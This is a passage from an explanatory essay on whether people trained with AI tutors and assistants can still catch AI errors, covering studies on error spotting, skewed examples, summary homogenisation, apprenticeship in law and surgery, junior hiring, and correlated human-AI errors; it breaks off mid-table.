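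Suppose a student reads 10,000 AI explanations over a degree. If 17% are wrong, as in the tissue experiments, the student sees 1,700 errors. If 0.14% are wrong, the student sees about 14 and learns far fewer false things. But if students notice one error in ten, the student with the worse tutor catches 170 errors and the other catches one or two. Catching so few over a whole degree gives a student very little practice at spotting errors and little reason to keep looking.

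*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. Yi and colleagues taught game theory or Python programming to 318 university students in a single session of about 100 minutes. Two-thirds of the students could use GPT-4o until the final exam. Yi and colleagues then grouped these students by how they mainly used it during the assignment.

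| Main behaviour | Game theory (158) | Python (54) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use it | 33 | 5 |
| Copied its answers | 47 | 28 |
| Tried the problem first | 47 | 16 |
| Checked or questioned its answers | 7 | 5 |
| Corrected its errors | 24 | 0 |

GPT-4o made enough mistakes in game theory that 24 students spent most of their effort correcting them. In Python it was almost always right, so students had little to correct. About half of the Python students mainly copied its answers, compared with 30% in game theory. The AI's accuracy may not explain the difference, because the courses attracted different students and had different kinds of problems. But copying is a sensible response to a tool that is nearly always right, especially when the assignment counts towards a cash bonus, as it did here.

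Students who corrected errors did better on the exam than those without AI, but students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try, check or correct. Students with GPT-4o, even those who had used it critically, became less worried about inaccurate answers than students without it.

Rarer errors are probably harder to learn to spot, but none of these studies tested this by varying the error rate and then giving everyone the same errors to find. Vicente and Matute's first paper offers some support, because people followed the AI's bad advice more often in the second half of the AI phase than in the first, as they got used to a system that was mostly right. Teachers could add errors to give learners the missing practice at spotting them.

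The few errors that remain could still do a lot of damage if the tutor makes the same 14 mistakes with every student. When those students later review a newer model's work, they will raise false alarms if the model no longer makes those mistakes and miss the errors if it still does.

### What an example tells a learner

A learner can catch a false statement by looking it up, but a skewed choice of examples misleads even when every statement is true, because people draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out.

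In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a custom-built toy with several hidden functions, including a tube that squeaked when pulled. An adult showed some children the squeak as if teaching them how the toy worked. With others, the adult seemed to set it off by accident. The children who were taught spent less time exploring the toy and found fewer of its other functions.

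That was a reasonable response. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy does one thing or four. If it does one thing, a helpful adult will show that one thing. If it does four, the adult might show only one of them in, say, 10% of lessons. After a lesson that shows one function, the chance that the toy has no others is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. An accidental squeak gives the child no such reason to stop looking. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) turned this into a general model, in which the learner weighs each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples if that hypothesis were true.

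The reasoning only works if the teacher chose the examples to show the learner what matters. A language model that gives the most typical case whenever someone asks for one isn't choosing examples that way. A student who takes the case as a teacher's choice may conclude that other kinds of patient are rare or unimportant. However, adults may not treat a chatbot as a teacher, and an experiment with a toy can't show whether they do.

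Adults do pick up proportions from AI output, though. Glickman and Sharot prompted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the images, although only 44% of US financial managers are men of any race. People were asked which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. They chose White men about 32% of the time before seeing some of these images and significantly more often afterwards. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns did not change. No single image was false, since many financial managers are White men.

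### Forty correct patient cases

The same thing could happen with patients. Imagine 1,000 people with the same symptoms, half of them women. A certain disease causes the symptoms in 100 of them, 60 women and 40 men. A student learns about the disease from 40 medically accurate cases written by an AI, in which 95% of the patients are women. The student also learns from a textbook that one in ten people with these symptoms has the disease.

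| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with the symptoms | 500 | 500 |
| People who have the disease | 60 | 40 |
| Actual chance of having it | 12% | 8% |
| Chance the student infers from the AI's cases | 19% | 1% |

If doctors should test anyone with more than a 5% chance of the disease, all 1,000 people should get the test. The student tests only the women and misses 40 of the 100 people with the disease, even though every sentence the student read was true. Forty cases from a real clinic would have included about 16 men, while the AI's forty would include two on average, and about one student in eight would see no men.

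An exam could easily fail to reveal this. If the school uses the same AI to write the exam, 95% of the patients with the disease will again be women, and the student will recognise the disease in nearly all of them, but would recognise it in only 60% of the patients who have it in a clinic. If the AI that the student later reviews also associates the disease with women, it will miss the same 40 men, and the student will approve its answer.

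GPT-4 wrote cases somewhat like these. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack and colleagues (2024) found that its patient cases exaggerated real differences between sexes and racial groups in how common diseases are. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result doesn't measure what current models do. A school can check its own tool by generating a few hundred cases and counting the patients in each group. It could also draw each patient's age, sex and ethnicity from hospital records and have the AI write only the rest. That would correct the characteristics the school chose to list, but it wouldn't add unusual symptoms or patients with two diseases at once.

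Educators are already trying out AI-made cases. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, 42 medical students and doctors diagnosed real and generated X-rays of healthy chests, pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They were right 61.9% of the time at first, and did about as well after the researchers told them some images were AI-generated. Their similar accuracy is a reassuring sign that the generated images were realistic, but a realistic set can still cover only some of the cases doctors see in a clinic.

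### Shallower knowledge from the same facts

Better examples may not be enough, because an AI summary also puts the facts together for the learner. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, who learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links. Participants then wrote advice on the topic for someone else. Those who had read summaries felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original, and other people were less likely to follow it.

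The effect appeared even when both groups saw the same core facts, so errors or omissions in the summary can't explain it. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves, much as the earlier trials suggested for debugging code. Participants still reported shallower knowledge when the summaries included live web links.

This seems to conflict with the Middlebury trial, in which students with ChatGPT scored higher on tests than students with a search engine. The two results are compatible if summaries are good for answering questions someone else has written but worse for deciding what to mention, which reviewers need to do when they ask what an AI's answer has left out. But advice to a stranger is only a rough stand-in for reviewing, since nobody asked these participants to find a fault in an AI's answer. Part of the evidence is also people's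 own impression of how much they learned.

### Asking a second AI tutor

A student who worries about one AI's habits could ask several AIs, which would help if they had different habits, as two teachers from different hospitals might. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) suggests that their habits are often the same. Parikh asked 105 language models from more than 20 developers to answer 96 simple requests, such as "Name a tree", with one word. Each model normally answered each request eight times.

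Oak made up 95% of the models' answers about trees. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When models didn't give the most common answer, they tended to give the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

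At those rates, a student who asked three randomly chosen models for a tree would get "oak" from all three about 86% of the time. In the median category, all three would give the favourite only about 20% of the time, so asking a second and third model would often produce a different example. A student could also ask one model for forty trees, since Parikh's test measures which example a model gives first, not what it knows. But the student would have to realise that there is more to ask for.

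Different models also pick out similar parts of a text as important, which affects every summary they write. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared 18 models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes. The median page had 70 sentences, and each model or reader picked 14. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, had 8.7.

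Much of that overlap arises because both people and models favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After Nakayashiki and Watanabe corrected for this, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected, and the two leading models shared 2.8 more. Those two models were unusually similar, as the median pair shared only about 1.3 more. Agreement was higher between newer models, at about 0.8 for two models from 2024 and 2.5 for two from 2026. The smallest models agreed no more than people did, so a student could get more variety from weaker tutors, though presumably also more errors.

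The best models agreed with readers about as well as readers agreed with each other, so a student who relies on an AI summary gets a selection no stranger than a classmate's notes would provide. The loss appears only across a whole class. Thirty students who read a chapter themselves will notice different things, and one of them may remember an important sentence. If they read AI summaries instead, they are more likely to miss the same sentence, even if they use different tools. Neither study looked at errors, but other work has found that leading models' forecasting errors are correlated too.

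### Prompts that make essays less alike

What people ask AI to do partly determines how similar their work becomes. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays using three different prompts. One asked the model simply to improve the essay, another told it to rewrite the essay in its own way, and the third asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and connect the paragraphs better. GPT-5 then scored every version.

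All three prompts made the essays much more alike in coherence, reducing the variance in coherence scores by 68% to 78%. When the prompt only asked for improvement, the weakest third of essays rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 and the strongest third from 3.5 to 4.1, which removed nearly all the difference between them. Few teachers would object to essays becoming alike by becoming more coherent.

The two vaguer prompts cut the variance in depth of argument by about half, while the prompt about argument raised it by 89%. The essays also varied more in how many viewpoints they considered, though only slightly with the argument prompt. This is good evidence that a model doesn't have to make everyone's work the same. A school that gives students a well-designed prompt may get more varied essays than one that leaves them to type "improve this".

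It is weaker evidence about what students think. No student chose a prompt or rewrote anything, so the extra variety in the arguments came from GPT-5-mini. A student could hand in one of these essays without being able to defend its counterarguments. The Middlebury students wrote their own essays with AI available, so their results are a better guide to ordinary use. Their essays were no more alike than those of students without AI.

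## How apprenticeship changes when AI does the junior's work

A student who has picked up false or narrow ideas from an AI may still lose them at work, where a senior colleague corrects their drafts for years. But the senior can only correct work the junior has done. When AI does that work, the junior gets less correction, and the employer has less reason to hire a junior. How much this harms the next generation of reviewers is uncertain. In the best workplace trial so far, experienced lawyers who worked with AI for three months became better at reviewing without it. Junior lawyers on average did not, but the trial tested only 24 juniors.

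### What a senior passes on

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the educational theorist Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn a trade by doing small but real parts of it alongside people who already practise it. Apprentice tailors in Liberia, for example, started with buttons and hems and learned to cut cloth much later. Their early mistakes were therefore easy to fix, whereas a bad cut would have wasted the material. By the time they learned to cut, they had also handled many finished garments.

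Being in the right workplace isn't enough to learn a trade. Lave and Wenger also discussed apprentice butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom worked at a wrapping machine where they couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting meat.

In most professions the important part of the work is thinking, which nobody can watch. Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman argued in 1989 that teachers therefore have to make that thinking visible, an approach they called cognitive apprenticeship. The expert works through a problem aloud, coaches the learner through the next one, and gradually helps less.

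Suppose a junior patent lawyer writes that one part of an invention is "essential". A partner crosses out the word and explains that a court could later use it to narrow what the patent protects. The junior learns why to avoid the word and what partners look for in a draft. If the junior stays long enough to see a rival exploit such a word in court, they also learn how much damage it can do.

An AI draft interferes with this even if the junior keeps the job. If the AI never writes "essential", the partner has nothing to cross out. If the draft contains a subtler mistake, the partner can correct it but can't tell whether the junior misunderstood the invention or just didn't read the draft closely.

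A partner who trained before ChatGPT also gives juniors a source of judgment independent of the AI, although they pick up the partner's bad habits too.

Some professions train people without first-hand experience of the consequences of decisions. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which models how AI changes the training of successive cohorts of workers, gives the example of historians. They study decisions made centuries before they were born and learn to reconstruct how each one looked before anyone knew the outcome. Junior reviewers could use old case files the same way, provided they commit to an answer before reading how the case ended.

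### Surgeons who no longer needed a second pair of hands

The clearest account of an apprenticeship breaking down comes from robotic surgery. In research published in 2019, Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, spent two years comparing robotic with traditional surgery at five sites and interviewed people about training at 13 leading US teaching hospitals.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way, then moves on to stitching and to larger parts of the operation as the surgeon comes to trust them. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and controls all the instruments alone. The surgeon can hand over control, but this slows the operation and gives the patient a less skilled operator, so trainees spend most of their time watching.

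Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic technique early, to the detriment of their general training. They rehearsed away from the operating theatre, although their teachers valued practice on real patients. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane called this "shadow learning" and found that it left the profession with over-specialised surgeons and too few experts.

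The surgical trainees lost chances to practice because the expert, using a robot, no longer needed their help. A partner who can get a first draft from an AI in a minute likewise no longer needs a junior to write it, although a surgical robot isn't an AI and a person still performs the operation. The trainees kept their posts and attended the operations throughout, so counting jobs would not have revealed the problem.

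### Paying for training with work

A teaching hospital has to train its residents even when surgeons don't need their help, but a law firm has no such duty and needs a reason to train anyone. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the usual reason, which is that juniors do menial work in exchange for training.

Their model assumes that the junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, as Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains. So the senior teaches slowly and keeps most of what the junior produces in the meantime. AI does basic work almost for free, which raises the level a junior must reach before being worth anything to the firm. It can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives the junior more to learn.

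Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as the novice, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces work worth X a year. Trainees earn nothing, but can leave at any time and earn whatever their current skill is worth. Everyone discounts future income at a rate r. To keep trainees from leaving, the firm has to teach them fast enough for their output to grow at the rate r. If training takes T years, they must start at an output of Xe^(−rT). Their growth exactly offsets the discounting, so in today's money the firm gains that starting output T times over:

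firm's gain = T × Xe^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the junior has to start from a lower level. The firm gains most when training lasts T = 1/r, and a finished trainee then produces e times as much as a new one. AI doesn't change this as long as a new trainee can outperform it. Once AI overtakes the new trainee, the firm has to start juniors at a higher level, and it runs out of things to teach them sooner.

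Here is what this gives when r is 20% a year.

| Yearly output AI can match | Yearly output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $150,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 years | $520,000 |
| $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $228,000 |
| $250,000 | $700,000 | 2.8 | 5 years | $1,288,000 |

Meeting the threshold guarantees the result, but missing it doesn't eliminate the firm's gain all at once. At a ratio of 2 the firm has lost only 6% of its gain. At 1.2 it has lost more than half, and a firm that spends $300,000 on teaching each junior would stop hiring them. In the last row AI does just as much of the junior's work, but training pays better than ever because AI has also more than doubled what an expert can produce. The simplified version somewhat overstates the firm's gain because it counts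 all of the junior's output, including work that AI could have done anyway.

Profitable training doesn't necessarily produce good reviewers. The simplified version assumes that the firm can bring a new junior up to AI's level at once, as if by handing over a manual. The earlier trials suggest that people need practice to learn to spot errors, and they would have got it during the years of routine work that the exchange no longer includes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by making expertise depend on both theory and practice. Without routine work to learn on, the model's supply of new experts dries up, and the loss is worse in fields where people learn mostly by doing. Trainees would then have to pay to practise in simulations instead of learning while they earn.

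A firm can also lose money on training that is worthwhile for the profession. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how a rival can hire away a junior after five years and benefit from skills that the first firm paid for. Firms used to accept this risk because juniors billed around 2,000 hours a year while they learned. Without those hours, each firm would be better off leaving the training to its rivals.

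### Who teaches the juniors who still have jobs

The next generation can lose expertise even if every junior finds work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices will accept low pay to work with the best, but wages can't fall below zero and nobody can borrow against future earnings, so the top experts have more applicants than places.

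When machines take over more routine tasks, each project needs fewer novices. Suppose 60 of 100 novices used to learn from experts with a skill of 10, and the other 40 from experts with a skill of 6. The next generation's average skill would be 8.4. If the top experts now take only 40 novices, weaker experts can hire the other 60, so all 100 still have jobs and total output goes up. But the next generation's average skill falls to 7.6, and its members pass on less to the generation after them.

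This loss does not occur if automation also saves the experts enough supervision time. A top expert who used to run one project with six novices might now run two with four each, so more novices would learn from the best. Growth also rises if new technology creates new tasks that need many workers. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go. Some reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

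Ide treats it as progress when more novices learn from the few best experts. Ide's model leaves out a drawback for reviewing. People who learned from the same mentor will tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them will provide fewer independent opinions, though those mistakes would at least come from the mentor and not the AI.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more optimistic about the long run. In their model, juniors and seniors do the same kind of task at different speeds, and a junior who is given tasks has a fixed chance of qualifying as a senior each year. For the number of seniors to stay constant, newly qualified juniors have to replace the seniors who leave, which means that:

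juniors per senior = (share of seniors leaving) / (share of juniors staying × chance of qualifying)

If 20% of juniors and 20% of seniors leave every year, and a junior has a 12.5% annual chance of qualifying, the firm needs two juniors per senior to keep its number of seniors steady. This ratio doesn't depend on how productive AI makes anyone, so a firm that freezes junior hiring when AI arrives will eventually return to it. If AI instead helps juniors qualify faster, the firm permanently needs fewer of them. Doubling the chance of qualifying halves the ratio to one junior per senior.

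In this model, the hiring freeze hurts a "lost cohort" who look for their first job while it lasts. The next cohort benefits because the firm has run short of seniors. Friebel and colleagues consider the possibilities that AI makes seniors more productive, makes juniors more productive or speeds up learning. But they leave out the possibility that matters most for reviewers, which is that juniors keep their jobs and learn less.

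*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fear that fewer entry-level jobs will mean less learning at work and eventually lower productivity. According to Ide, the paper models how automation and new tasks together affect what people learn by doing and whether they become managers.

### Fewer junior jobs, for disputed reasons

Young Americans are finding less work in the occupations most exposed to AI. The best-known figures come from the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the payroll company ADP, which covers roughly one in six US workers (Fortune, 2026). Friebel and colleagues cite an early estimate that early-career hiring in exposed fields fell 16% while demand for senior workers held steady. By September 2026, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter on work and education, put the employment gap for workers aged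 22 to 25 at 19%.

Silicon Canals reports that firms opened this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. That makes the gap hard to see from inside a company. If a manager gives an experienced analyst an AI tool and then puts off hiring the next graduate, no redundancy appears in the statistics. A Census Bureau paper from April 2026 found a similar pattern in separate data.

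The cause is less clear. Google economists blamed interest rates, and other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, the pandemic and remote work. Remote work is a serious rival explanation because it spread through many of the same office jobs as AI and makes juniors harder to supervise. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes the problem to firms hiring and firing few people. That would hurt young people most, since firms that lose few staff have few openings.

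One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the firms that adopt AI are the ones that cut junior posts. Friebel and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. In a study of 62 million US workers, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. In Denmark, early-career employment also declined, but the firms using AI mostly reorganised tasks without reducing headcount. AI probably explains some of the fall in the US, but it's too early to say how much.

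The cause of a hiring freeze matters because it determines whether the jobs come back. Lower interest rates would end a freeze caused by high rates, but a firm that has permanently handed its routine work to AI has no reason to resume hiring. Either way, people who aren't hired lose some of their training. Researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) call entry-level tasks "the curriculum through which workers accumulate the human capital" that they need later.

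### Patent lawyers after three months with AI

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested whether juniors who have jobs still learn when AI helps with the work. The trial followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Park (2026) describes the design in detail in a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*.

Within each firm, the researchers randomly gave about two-thirds of the lawyers a Google writing tool called InFlow, which could rewrite passages, give feedback on a draft and find inconsistencies in it. The rest kept their usual legal software. Everyone drafted a patent for a fictional product after about ten days and another after about 90, and only the InFlow group could use AI. All the lawyers then had to work without AI to correct an AI-written patent draft full of errors of substance and style,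 and list its strengths and weaknesses. Lawyers at an outside firm graded all the work without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | AI allowed | Lawyers who finished (without InFlow / with) | Effect of having InFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | InFlow group only | 35 / 70 | +0.34 SD |
| Second draft | InFlow group only | 31 / 67 | +0.38 SD |
| Correcting a faulty draft | Nobody | 29 / 62 | +0.32 SD |

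Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, improved the most when they had the tool. On the last task, however, seniors who had used InFlow scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't, while juniors showed no average gain. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, written by two members of the team, the juniors had more high scores and more low ones.

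This trial comes closest to testing a reviewer's job after months of working with AI, and the result for seniors is encouraging. After three months of using the tool, they were better at finding faults without it. David Autor, the MIT economist who led the study, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that only people who "already had foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. That is plausible, because a senior can practise reviewing by comparing each AI draft with what they already know. A junior may simply accept the draft.

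The result for juniors is much weaker than the headlines suggest. Only 24 of them did the last task, and only seven of those had worked without InFlow. The margin of error on the difference is therefore roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so AI could have helped or harmed juniors a good deal without producing a detectable difference. The split is also hard to trust, because seven people are too few to show how widely junior lawyers' scores normally vary. Even for the seniors, the same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5, though adjusting for differences between firms and graders could narrow it.

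The last task may also have favoured seniors. Autor and colleagues say it resembles the judgment work that seniors normally do without AI, whereas juniors mostly write drafts. A junior could have become better at drafting unaided without becoming better at correcting someone else's draft, and no task measured unaided drafting.

The trial was smaller than planned. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants, who would critique drafts in both rounds. But the lawyers did the correction task only once, so there is no earlier score to show whether the groups started out equal. About a third of the lawyers didn't finish, although the share was similar in both groups. The InFlow group also received extra training materials on writing patents with AI, which could account for part of their gain.

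Lichtenberg reports that Google conducted and paid for the study, that all six of Autor's co-authors work for Google, and that the law firms draft patents for it. These ties are a reason for some caution about the gains, but they are less likely to explain the disappointing result among juniors.

These juniors weren't trained with AI from the start either. Most of them probably went to law school before ChatGPT existed, so they had more independent judgment to build on than today's students will have. Nordqvist (*AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, 2026) also rightly notes that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

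### Juniors who hand over judgment and juniors who keep it

Juniors may split according to whether they use AI to think or to avoid thinking. James Prather and colleagues saw something like this in 2024 when they watched and interviewed 21 novice programmers working with AI tools. Some students already knew what they wanted to write, used the AI to write it faster, and ignored its bad suggestions. Students who struggled became more confused as they followed the AI, and often overestimated how well they had done. Because all but one student finished the assigned problem, the finished programs alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

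The doubts that junior developers expressed in *Verification-Conditioned Use* are useful because a developer who notices the problem can decide to attempt the next task alone. But interviews can't show how many do this or whether it works.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) provides some evidence from elite student programmers in a contest that bans AI. Among newer competitors who had qualified, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI did better in the contest. This shows that heavy AI use and strong unaided skill can go together. It can't show that AI practice helps most people, because competitors who had let AI do their thinking would probably have failed to qualify and wouldn't be in the data.

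Juniors also seem to use AI more than their managers do. The Signal, a newsletter, reports OpenAI figures on companies that had adopted its tools. Six months after adoption, early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than executives. The newsletter also cites a survey of more than 1,600 salaried US workers by BambooHR, a software company, in which over a third said knowledge now passes between colleagues mainly through AI. If that is roughly right, many juniors are asking an AI the questions they would once have asked a senior colleague, so the senior never finds out what the juniors don't understand.

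### When the supervisor also learned from AI

Most juniors today still have supervisors who trained without AI. Brookings argues that the current productivity gains from AI depend on this older expertise. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that weaker learning among juniors may eventually spread to senior roles. In about 15 years, many supervisors will have learned with AI and may share some of its mistakes.

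When a supervisor approves an AI's mistake, the junior may learn it as correct. In the earlier hospital example, a reviewer with a ρ of 0.3 missed nearly five times as many AI errors as an equally accurate independent reviewer, so juniors taught by such a supervisor would see far more mistakes approved. Some of those mistakes would then enter reports, textbooks and medical notes under a human name. AI companies train new models on such text, and they would have little reason to filter out a mistake that an expert had apparently checked.

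Nobody has observed this over two generations of professionals, so the evidence consists of models. The simplest is iterated learning, in which each person learns only from what the previous person produced. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed in 2007 that if learners update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then pick a belief at random in proportion to its probability, the first teacher's knowledge gradually disappears, and beliefs end up matching what the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any evidence.

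Suppose there are two possible beliefs about a disease, and new learners lean 80% to 20% towards the false one, perhaps because of the examples an AI has shown them. The first teacher knows the truth. Each lesson has a 90% chance of pointing to what its teacher believes. The table shows the chance that each learner in the chain ends up with the true belief, with and without one real case that has a 90% chance of pointing to the truth.

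| Learner in the chain | Taught only by the previous learner | Also sees one real case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 81% |
| Second | 43% | 70% |
| Third | 32% | 64% |
| Tenth | 20% | 57% |

Clearer lessons would slow the fall in the middle column but wouldn't change its final value. Only evidence from outside the chain changes that value, and here one real case per learner nearly triples the share who end up right. Real professions have far more outside evidence. But this result depends on each learner's real case being a fresh observation, which a case summary written by an AI might not be.

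In Andrew Peterson's 2024 model of "knowledge collapse", people can pay full price for information drawn from everything that is known, or get a discount on AI information, which covers only the common and central part. In Peterson's main simulation, a 20% discount on AI information leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. The drift slows if people notice that rare knowledge has become valuable and pay to find it. A reviewer has an incentive to seek that knowledge only if someone rewards catching unusual errors, since a reviewer who approves everything will look just as good on ordinary cases.

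In a 2026 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, a better AI can leave everyone worse off in the long run. People in the model need general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own situation. When they work to understand their own situation, they also add a little to the shared knowledge, much as a doctor who puzzles over one patient may notice something useful about the disease. An AI that gives accurate personal advice removes the reason to make that effort. Each person decides better today, but if the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough, the shared knowledge eventually collapses. A collapse is less likely if there are better ways to pool what people learn, or if people keep making an effort even when good advice is available.

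The conclusion holds only if new general knowledge comes from people. If AI systems can add to the stock of general knowledge themselves, it needn't shrink, but it would then be a poor independent baseline for checking those systems.

Under all three models, the danger is likely to vary by field, because some fields get outside evidence much sooner than others. A programmer finds out within seconds that a program has crashed, and a doctor can learn from a biopsy within days that a diagnosis was wrong. A court may not test the wording of a patent until ten years after the lawyer wrote it, if it ever does.

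## Could AI-trained reviewers still catch the AI's errors?

AI-trained reviewers could probably catch many of the AI's errors, but fewer than equally accurate reviewers who trained without AI. A reviewer can be useful without being fully independent of the AI. The second hospital reviewer in the earlier example had a ρ of 0.3 and still caught half of the AI's mistakes. Nobody knows how large the loss would be, because no study has given the same cases to people trained with and without AI and compared both groups' errors with the AI's. Most of the evidence comes from people who learned their skills without AI and then either took its advice or judged the same cases separately.

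### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that AI-trained experts' errors will always be correlated with the AI's. The weaker claim is that their errors overlap with the AI's more than they would have if the experts had trained differently.

Taken literally, the strong claim is probably true but unimportant. Some cases are hard for everyone, so even a doctor who qualified in 1990 makes errors that correlate with a model's. If the correlation ρ had to be zero, hardly anyone would be qualified to review anything.

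People taught by an AI can see at least some of its mistakes, so the more alarming reading of the claim, that they can't, is false as a general statement. In the game theory course described earlier, 24 of the 158 students who had GPT-4o spent most of their effort correcting it. Learners also get information from patients, colleagues and programs that crash.

But AI-trained reviewers may be unable to catch particular errors. If a whole cohort has learned from an AI that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't, and has never seen evidence against it, none of them will catch the mistake when the AI repeats it, however carefully they read. How much this matters depends on how many such errors there are, which is a question about the weaker claim.

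The weaker claim can be tested by having AI-trained people and equally accurate people who trained without the AI judge the same cases unaided. If the claim is right, the AI-trained group will have a higher ρ with the AI. A difference of this kind appeared within a single session in the inherited-bias experiments. Years of work could shrink it by exposing people to more outcomes that contradict the AI, or widen it by exposing them to more of the AI's answers.

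### Better individuals and worse groups

*Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) studied how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that an AI doesn't. The paper combined a mathematical model, experiments in which people received AI advice, and simulations of groups based on the experimental data. With advice, individuals became more accurate on average, but their answers became more alike and unique human knowledge fell. Simulated groups of people who had worked with the AI did far worse than simulated groups of people who had not.

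A group can get worse even when all its members get better. In a made-up example, an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. Eleven people are each right on 70% when working alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's and of each other's. With advice, each person adopts the AI's answer 80% of the time and otherwise keeps their own.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person is right | 70% | 78% |
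| That person is right and the AI is wrong | 14% | 3% |
| The majority of eleven is right | 92% | 80% |

People working without advice make mistakes on different cases, so the majority corrects them. When they take the AI's advice, most are wrong wherever the AI is wrong, and the majority does no better than the AI alone. An employer who tested reviewers one at a time would see only the first row and conclude that the tool had helped. Real people's errors overlap even without AI, so a real majority would correct fewer mistakes to begin with, and the group would have less of that benefit to lose.

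This is good evidence that accuracy and independence can move in opposite directions, but Fügener and colleagues studied advice, not years of training. In the made-up example, people would return to 70% and to full independence as soon as the advice stopped. An AI-trained reviewer would keep only what they had learned from the AI's answers, which might be much less than they would copy from a screen. But what they had learned could also be harder to remove, because they would no longer know which of their beliefs came from the AI.

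Fügener and colleagues also found that personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups. So at least part of the loss seems to come from giving everyone the same advice, and a different AI design could avoid it.

### People and models already shared biases

Language models learned from what people wrote, so even people who have never used one may share its mistakes. Spiro measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among three AI models. Spiro also looked on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, for mistakes that models and people have in common.

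Spiro first tested whether the models had influenced the Metaculus crowd. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards what the models would later predict, but mainly because both were moving towards what actually happened. After adjusting for that, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%.

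The study had 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of that size about three times out of four. Spiro estimates that a proper test would need around 500 questions. A bigger problem for applying the result to training is that the second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and that Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. Even if AI strongly influences people who learn forecasting with it, this test had almost no chance of showing that.

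Spiro's last test is more interesting. It compared how far the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of events in five categories. (Negative numbers are underestimates.)

| Category | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | 7.9 points | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | 7.4 | 6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | 12.1 | −1.6 | 16.8 |
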